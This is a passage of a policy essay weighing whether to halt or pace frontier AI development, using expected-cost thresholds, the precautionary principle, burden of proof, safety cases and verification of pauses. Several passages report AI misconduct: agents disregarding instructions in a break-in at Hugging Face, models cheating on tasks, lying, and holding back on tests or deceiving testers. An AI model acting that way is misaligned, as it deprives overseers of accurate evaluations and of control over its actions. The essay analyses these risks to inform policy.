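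Jeffrey's view that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses is good advice for AI, where the same estimate may justify a duty to report incidents but not a halt to development. A scientist who announces that there is "no convincing evidence" of catastrophic risk has already decided how much evidence is enough, usually without saying which policy the evidence would have to justify. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

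Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that long before scientists report a result, they make choices that depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Toxicologists who give animals dioxin, for example, must decide how large an increase in cancer counts as an effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. Scientists also decide whether to trust doubtful data and how to interpret them. Politicians who don't know about these choices cannot correct for them.

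AI testers face the same choice when they decide how much suspicious behaviour is enough to classify a model as dangerous. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous. A strict test misses 40% of these and wrongly flags 1% of safe models, while a lenient one misses 10% and wrongly flags 20%. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per model is 1.01 with the strict test and 0.44 with the lenient one. If a missed danger is only twice as bad, the figures are 0.05 and 0.20, and the strict test is better. Testers can follow Jeffrey's advice only in part, but they can publish the error rates for several cut-offs so that others can see how the choice affects the results.

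### What waiting costs

A government need not choose between acting now and never acting. It can also wait for a clear warning. Suppose p is 5%, L is 100, C is 1, and acting would prevent the loss entirely. Acting now costs 1, while never acting has an expected cost of 5. Let w be the chance that, if the danger is real, a clear warning arrives while there is still time to act. The government then pays C if the warning comes and L if it does not, so the expected cost of waiting is:

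p × [w × C + (1 − w) × L]

When w is 90%, waiting costs about 0.55, which is less than acting now. When w is 50%, it costs about 2.5. The two policies cost the same when w is about 81%. The higher the risk, the more reliable the warning has to be:

| Chance of catastrophe without action | Waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 91% |
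| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

For a warning to prevent a disaster, a sign of danger has to appear, someone has to recognise it, and the authorities have to respond in time. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three, w, is 73%, which is too low for waiting to be the better choice when p is 5%. Recognition failed at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff let a test continue after a security alert. Governments can raise w by naming in advance the observations that would oblige them to act.

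The absence of AI disasters so far is more reassuring if dangerous systems are likely to show warning signs first. Anyone who dismisses that absence because such signs are rare would be inconsistent to then recommend waiting for one.

The example leaves out several things, and most of these omissions make waiting look better than it is. If a safe world has a 10% chance of producing a false alarm that the government acts on, the cost of waiting with w at 90% rises from 0.55 to 0.64. Delay may also make action more expensive, for instance because more businesses have come to depend on the technology. If acting late costs 10 times as much as acting now, the cost of waiting rises from 0.55 to 0.95. Whether late action still works matters more. If it prevents only 80% of the loss, waiting costs about 1.4, even with w at 90%.

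However, an early measure may be badly designed because people do not yet understand the danger. If acting now removes only 60% of the risk, the total expected cost is 3, including both the measure and the remaining danger. Waiting for a warning that has only an even chance of arriving has an expected cost of 2.5, provided that late action works perfectly. A government may also be able to act now and improve the measure later, an option the example leaves out.

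### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers have faced similar choices about chemicals, medicines and the climate, and many have adopted some form of the precautionary principle. It goes back to German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it appear in at least 14 international documents, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003). In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed to a weak version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they should not put off cost-effective measures just because scientists are not yet certain. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever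 wants to carry out the activity. In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein notes that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

The weak version is a good answer to people who would wait for proof that AI is dangerous before acting. It does not justify any particular measure, because it covers only cost-effective ones, and identifying those requires estimates of p, r, L and C. Sunstein agrees that even a low risk can justify regulation, and compares precautions to insurance.

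Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who demands more tests of a new drug may keep a harmful drug off the market, but may also delay one that would have saved lives. Continuing AI development could cause harm if a system escapes control, but halting it could also cause harm, for example if people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. The strong version would therefore forbid both. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and fail to consider the side effects of regulation.

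Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answers that the principle neither requires eliminating all risk nor ignores trade-offs. On this reading, companies have to show that their products are safe enough, which makes them study the dangers before anyone suffers harm. That avoids the paralysis, because they don't have to prove that nothing could go wrong. But then the principle no longer settles how much risk is acceptable, and regulators still need something like the threshold to decide.

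Some philosophers defend precaution as a rule for situations where nobody can give probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that ordinary decision theory works well when people know the possible outcomes and how likely they are. When people don't know the probabilities, they might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought this rule absurdly pessimistic as a general policy, since it treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much harm as possible. But he thought it was sometimes right, and wrote that nobody had explained when.

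Adapting conditions from John Rawls, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should attend only to the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. He also restricts the rule to "realistic outcomes". According to Hopster, other philosophers add similar requirements, including Henry Shue, who calls his the "anti-paranoia requirement". Without such a limit, the rule would require precautions against any imaginable disaster.

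Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by factors of a hundred or more, so it is reasonable to call the probabilities unreliable. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but it is less clear whether it is a realistic outcome, though the break-ins of 2026 make it harder to dismiss the idea of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because people with incurable diseases and people in poor countries may care a great deal about what advanced AI could do. The cautious option must also have an acceptable worst case, and a halt would not have one if it could lead to a war or leave the most reckless developer in the lead.

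Another drawback of choosing AI policy by the worst case is that it ignores how likely that case is. A measure that cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% leaves the worst outcome as bad as before, so by this rule it is no improvement. Most proposals short of a permanent ban would reduce the chance of extinction without eliminating it. Gardiner's conditions might support an option that ruled out the catastrophe, if one existed, but they cannot help a government choose between measures that only make it less likely.

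### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting now and waiting the "evidence dilemma". They say it is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. The evidence for some dangers, such as criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, is solid, but the case for dangers from future capabilities depends more on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. An earlier edition of their report also said that a sudden leap in capabilities could leave too little time to reduce the risk. In the waiting example, faster progress lowers w unless people also notice danger faster.

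In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address. They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of those risks could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. They also called for more transparency, early warning systems, and a plan that matches possible future conditions to policy responses, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on how to respond to each outcome. Newsom vetoed the bill that month, saying that AI rules should be based on empirical evidence.

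*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for action can prevent people from gathering that evidence. It also argues that what researchers know about AI is biased towards what companies choose to disclose and what is easy to measure. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI.

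A record without disasters can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. After those nine flights, Laplace's rule of succession would still have given a 1 in 11 chance of disaster on the next one.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in those campaigns: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that 5 of the 17 people who signed the 2024 proposal had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. The tobacco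 comparison is also imperfect, because there was strong evidence by the 1960s that smoking killed people, while people still dispute whether comparable evidence exists for catastrophic AI risk.

The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registers of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February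 2025, the European Union had nine of these in place and the United States had one. The 2024 proposal also favours transparency and incident reporting, though it leaves open what governments should require.

The threshold for acting supports both sides' main points. A halt is a major commitment and costs far more than a register, so it needs a higher probability of catastrophe to justify it. But a "high evidentiary standard" could mean a probability of 10% or 90%, and the right figure depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Focusing on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds, makes sense for dangers that search engines already pose in a milder form. It makes little difference for loss of control, because that risk wouldn't exist without AI.

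In the waiting example, better evidence could be worth almhalf the cost of the full measure. With a 5% risk and a 50% chance of a timely warning, the government does best to act now, at a cost of 1. If process rules raised the chance of a warning to 90%, it could wait instead, at an expected cost of 0.55. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.45 for those rules.

Casper and colleagues consider the downside of one such rule, registering large models, negligible because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration but not for everything on their list. Independent risk assessments can be slow and expensive, and tests can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

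What counts as evidence matters as much as how much is needed. If only harm that has already happened counts, nobody can ever have enough evidence to act against extinction. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reject this narrow definition and also count simulations, tests against deliberate attacks and comparisons with historical cases. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. But people know this because they understand the physics, and no equally reliable theory predicts how AI systems will behave. Predictions about AI are still evidence, though usually with a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 than predictions about nuclear weapons.

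### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It matters when credible estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the threshold for acting, such as estimates from 0.1% to 10% with a threshold of 2%. Regulators then cannot impose the measure if they have to prove danger, but they can if developers have to prove safety.

One reason to place the burden of proof on developers is that they have most of the evidence. They can study their models before release, read the test records and pay for more research. If regulators have to prove danger, a company may be better off not looking for it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down possible dangers in their products, because the documents could help an opponent in court. Developers also receive much of the profit from a new model, while people who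 never agreed to the risk would share the losses.

There are also good reasons to place the burden of proof on regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to justify doing so. Large companies can afford to assemble proof of safety more easily than small ones, so requiring it could reduce competition. Nobody can prove that a complex system will never cause a catastrophe. If a government demands proof that no developer could provide, it has in effect halted development and should have to justify that.

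Lawyers separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and the same division would answer many of these objections. Developers could be required to produce the evidence in every case, since they can do so most easily. How convincing that evidence must be could depend on the measure at stake. A developer who wants to avoid an inexpensive safeguard would need to show that the risk is extremely low. To avoid a halt, it would only need to show that the risk is below the much higher level that would justify one.

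Engineers call the document that does this a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI model, it should first define "safe enough". If L is 100, C is 1 and stopping the model would remove all the risk, the developer has to show that the risk is below 1%. The developer must also allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 20% if it is not. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.2% and the case succeeds, but with 95% confidence the risk is just over 1% and the case fails.

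The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Each claim needs different evidence:

- To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to get its best performance, which is difficult if it can recognise a test and hold back. This claim is also becoming less plausible as models improve.
- To rely on safeguards, the developer has to show that they are switched on and that one failure would not disable several of them. OpenAI's test in July 2026 met neither condition.
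- To show that a model would not try to cause harm, the developer needs evidence that it behaves well when it does not expect anyone to be watching. This is probably the hardest claim to support with current methods.

Combining all three makes a case stronger, but by less than it seems, because a model that deceives its testers about its abilities may also deceive them about its intentions. Independent experts need enough access to check the evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend such checks under the motto "trust but verify", partly because oil companies misled the public about climate change despite warnings in their own research. A new model also needs a new case, unless its developer can show that the old one still applies.

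Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards before releasing new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers added these safeguards without waiting for proof of the danger, but they did not consider the uncertainty enough reason to withhold the models.

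## The argument for halting or slowing frontier development

People who want to "pause AI" can mean different things. A fixed pause would stop the training of more capable systems for a set period. A conditional halt would last until developers had met some test of safety, and an indefinite ban would have no planned end. Pacing would limit how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping development. News reports often confuse these proposals. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a pause, but the headline in The Straits Times (2026) was *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*.

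### The main calls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not heed it, as the institute's *Statement* (2026) notes.

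On October 22, 2025, the institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Signatories disagree about what the statement asks for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as a global ban and not a temporary pause, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. As worded, it is a conditional halt, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, so the halt could last indefinitely. It also doesn't specify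 which of today's training runs would have to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more specific proposal in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of their 2025 book. Governments would ban superintelligence, restrict research that leads towards it, and prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is a low limit, since two open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as many operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They propose a similar agreement that would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

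The calls from inside AI companies in 2026 were more limited. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, argues for an option to slow or pause, and says the company expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

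In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

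| Call | What would stop or slow | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | No set end |
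| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nothing yet, but a verified pause would become possible | To be agreed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet, but governments would have tools for pacing | To be agreed |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate at which capabilities improve | Long enough for safety work to keep up |

### Five premises

Most of these calls rely on some version of the same argument:

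1. A catastrophic loss of control is a serious possibility at capabilities that may arrive soon.
2. It could be irreversible, so people could not count on learning from the first disaster.
3. Safety research is behind, and researchers would use extra time well.
4. Companies and governments can coordinate a slowdown and verify it.
5. The reduction in risk is worth the cost.

The premises correspond to the terms of the earlier threshold, by which a measure is worth its cost if p × r × L > C. Premise 1 is about p, the probability of a catastrophe, and premise 2 is about L, the loss. Premises 3 and 4 together determine r, the share of the risk that the measure removes:

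r = chance that the slowdown holds × share of the risk that the extra time would remove

Suppose p is 10% and L is 100. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of holding, and the extra time would remove 40% of the risk, r is 12% and the expected saving is 1.2. If the chance of holding rises to 80%, the expected saving is 3.2. The question in premise 5 is whether the expected saving exceeds C, which includes everything people lose by getting better AI later.

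### How fast and how dangerous

Premise 1 makes claims about both speed and danger, and the evidence for speed is better. Anthropic reported in June that the length of software task that models can complete half the time was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. It also said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

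More code is not the same as faster progress. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks these figures show that the technology is helpful and not that it has made "a great leap". Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one fast part can speed up a whole process. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast:

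overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI makes half of the work eight times as fast, the whole goes only 1.8 times as fast, and improving that half alone could never more than double the overall speed. Larger speedups therefore depend on whether AI can take over the other half, especially deciding what to try next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done. A Claude model that could see how the work turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models' research judgement was improving, but in June it was still worse than that of researchers at their best.

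Events since then have supported Anthropic's position on speed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities models need for AI research are improving fast. In November, several forecasters also moved their dates sharply earlier.

The claim that fast progress is dangerous needs separate support, since control might improve just as fast. Amodei mainly cites the break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that a group of agents that disregarded their instructions in the same way but were more capable could do catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Scher and colleagues point to more ordinary failures. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick frontier models into breaking their rules, and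 the models still cheat on tasks and lie. If developers can't solve these problems, Scher and colleagues see little reason to expect them to solve the much harder problem of controlling a superintelligence.

A critic can answer that companies tolerate such faults because they do little damage, and would work harder to prevent more damaging ones. That may be true of cheating on coding tasks, but it explains the break-ins less well, since OpenAI had every reason to prevent an attack on another company. The evidence is enough to support premise 1, which requires only a serious possibility. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. The evidence is not enough to support the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence.

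The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a pause, says that three years after the 2023 letter, humans have not gone extinct and American unemployment is low. The letter did not predict extinction by 2026, so this is little evidence about the risk from future systems. But developers have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, which is some evidence against the view that GPT-4 was the right place to stop.

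### Warnings from people with a stake

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from companies that sell AI, and a leading company has an interest in rules that would preserve its lead. Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days before its June report, soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Giansiracusa doubts that the report was "a genuine call to slow down". Others in the industry, and some White House officials, regard the company's warnings as a way to slow its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that he is not worried enough to delay the share sale and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic.

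A company's warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a company would warn the public with probability 60% if it had found a real danger and 20% if there were none. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and a warning raises the estimated probability of danger from 20% to 43%. If commercial motives would lead the company to give the same warning half the time even when there was no danger, the ratio is 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 23%.

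The people who gave the warnings also have different motives. Employees who own shares in an AI company could lose money if development slows, so signing goes partly against their interests. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, who are direct competitors and would not all gain from preserving Anthropic's lead. But they asked only for tools, which requires little sacrifice from them now. The 1,386 signatures are also far from independent judgements, because the signatories come from a few companies, work with the same models and read the same arguments.

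Actions that go against a company's commercial interests are better evidence of its concern than statements. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic has said only that it would expect to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same, and it has given up nothing so far by saying so. Some signatories of the 2025 statement, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have no frontier product to sell. Readers should be most skeptical of claims they cannot check, such as Anthropic's figures about its own productivity. An argument that anyone can check is no weaker because someone with a stake in the outcome made it. The same skepticism applies to executives and investors who say that the risks are small.

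### Whether the first disaster would be the last

Engineers made aircraft and nuclear plants safer by studying accidents. Premise 2 is that this approach could fail for AI. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the economic upheaval, wars, terrorism or oppression that AI might bring, but not AI systems able to permanently disempower it.

Barnett and colleagues reply that smaller losses of control would come first, while people could still correct them. The strength of this reply depends on what share of serious failures would be irreversible. If the share is 5%, the first serious failure has a 95% chance of being reversible and could serve as a warning. But if developers fix only the visible symptoms and four more failures follow, the chance that at least one of the five is irreversible is 23%. If the share is 50%, waiting for the first serious failure means accepting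 an even chance that it is irreversible. The share probably rises as systems become more capable.

The record of 2026 is mixed on this point. Many companies searched their test records after the Hugging Face break-in, and some changed their practices. But OpenAI's repairs in early July had failed to prevent the break-in. Amodei expects a takeover of the internet to be the first disaster that becomes possible. It would do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but people could recover from it. His forecast therefore supports both the view that a limited catastrophe could come soon and the view that it might serve as a warning.

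Premise 2, that a disaster could be irreversible, is plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that safety methods must work on the first try, which nothing observed so far establishes. Irreversibility is still a reason to act earlier, because governments can end an unnecessary pause but cannot undo an extinction. However, a pause could also do irreversible harm if it delays cures and patients die waiting for them.

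### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, and were incapable of significant deception, manipulation or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (how well a model's goals match its developers' intentions) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all these things, so researchers can observe how good and bad behaviour arise in systems that resemble the dangerous ones. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

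Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose half of what researchers learn about one generation of models still applies to the next. Findings from five generations before the first dangerous system would then keep about 3% of their value by the time that system arrives, while findings from one generation before would keep half. But the same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown again, because next year's models will be even more useful to study, and nobody knows in advance which generation will be the last safe one.

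Amodei's question also had a partial answer in 2023. The open letter called for new regulators, independent audits, tracking of large computing facilities, liability rules and public funding for safety research. Governments could have worked on most of these regardless of what GPT-4 could do. Amodei now lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing, and that reason applied equally in 2023.

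It is harder to know whether more time would bring enough progress. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI and that the research is at too early a stage, which is why they expect a halt to last so long and why, on their view, a year or two would help little. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is more encouraging. Researchers gave AI agents the open safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score was how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

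The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But it suggests that safety researchers could get more done in a year now than they could in 2023. It also supports the best objection to a complete halt, which is that more capable models might speed up safety research further, while a halt would leave researchers with today's tools. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for a slowdown in which companies move people and computing power from capabilities to safety. The delay alone would achieve little if companies spent it preparing their next products.

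### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A slowdown by one company or country would achieve much less than a joint one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic says that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

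The case that this is possible rests mainly on chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could track them. The draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website would give countries 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies look for hidden clusters by methods such as monitoring electricity use and interviewing whistleblowers.

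Limits on computing power would weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after three years what now takes 27 times as many. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms too, though this restriction would be harder to verify because the research can be done on a whiteboard. Anthropic is less optimistic even about verifying limits on training runs, which it considers far easier to conceal than missile silos. It cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that verification can work, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build.

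The Internet Governance Project objects that states would not trust one another, would have strong reasons to cheat, and could not force a large power to comply even if they caught it. A simple condition shows how these problems are connected. Let G be what a country gains by cheating undetected, P what it loses if caught, and d the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if:

d > G ÷ (G + P)

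If the penalty for cheating is as large as the gain, a detection rate above 50% is enough to deter it. If the penalty is a tenth of the gain, inspectors need to catch more than 91% of cheats. If there is no penalty, no rate of detection will deter anyone. This is the project's strongest point. However, the other countries could respond to cheating by resuming development themselves, which would be a real penalty for a government that fears an unrestrained race. It would be hardly any penalty for a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, so premise 4 depends on whether the major powers come to accept premise 1.

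#### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, the key step for making commitments verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for them. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development.

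Two companies have taken first steps toward embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of them will place six people at the company for four months with more limited access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

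Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires their presence, whereas an AI company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators. He also argues that because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, evaluators who earn much less will eventually want to work for the company they are checking. He compares this to Arthur Andersen's relationship with the energy company Enron, which it audited before Enron collapsed in 2001. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company, but not ones who hope for a job there. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

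Legal powers and better pay would answer much of this criticism. Even then, embedded evaluators could verify a slowdown only at companies that admit them. They would be little help against a secret project elsewhere, so they would be much more useful for Amodei's plan for companies in democratic countries than for his global plan.

#### The moratorium of 1974

Scientists have paused their own work because of a danger nobody had observed. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume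 under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the following year and later relaxed them as experience showed the risks were lower than many had feared.

The episode shows that experts can agree to stop without waiting for an accident, use the time to design safeguards, and then start again. It is a good precedent for a short, conditional halt, but a weaker one for halting AI, because relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and hardly any companies had products to sell. The researchers also gave up only some experiments, and only for about seven months.

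No one had to verify what a hostile government was doing, either. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later included genetic engineering. This violated a treaty it had signed in 1972, which did not provide for inspections. The 2023 letter cites other technologies that society has restricted, including human cloning and changes to the human germline, but governments never thought their national power depended on those.

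### What a ban needs and pacing does not

An indefinite ban and a policy of pacing both use the five premises, but a ban needs stronger versions of them:

| Premise | Indefinite ban | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger | High enough to justify giving up further frontier progress | High enough to justify some delay |
| 2. Irreversibility | Warnings would probably come too late | Some disasters could be irreversible |
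| 3. Use of time | No short delay would be enough | A year or two would help considerably |
| 4. Coordination | Nearly every country, for decades, including limits on research | The leading companies at first, then more countries |
| 5. Cost | Worth a very large loss | Worth a smaller one |

The two camps differ most clearly on the third row. Suppose dangerous systems are three years away at the present speed, and safety researchers need five years. A six-month pause would give them only three and a half years, but halving the speed of progress would give them six. If they need 30 years, halving the speed would not be enough, and only a halt of about 27 years would. People who agree on everything else can therefore support different policies because they disagree about whether safety will take a few more years or decades.

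The greatest weakness of a ban is that it may not hold. Suppose a ban would remove 90% of the risk if it held but has only a 10% chance of holding, while pacing would remove 20% and has a 50% chance. The ban then removes 9% of the risk on average and pacing removes 10%, at a much lower cost. If governments became frightened enough to give the ban a 50% chance of holding, it would remove 45% on average. These figures assume that a failed ban does no harm, but it could increase the risk if cautious developers stopped and reckless ones did not.

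Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow, so it can be enforced only if someone can measure those capabilities. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A ban on training runs above a fixed size would largely avoid this problem, because inspectors would have to count chips and operations rather than judge how capable a model had become.

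## The argument against halting

Some opponents of a halt think the risk from AI is small. Others, such as Amodei, take the risk seriously but still want frontier development to continue. Together they make four main arguments: a halt would delay great benefits, it would let worse developers take the lead, it could increase the danger, and the evidence is too weak to justify it. Each argument could succeed even if the others failed, and they count against different kinds of halt.

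### What people would lose by waiting

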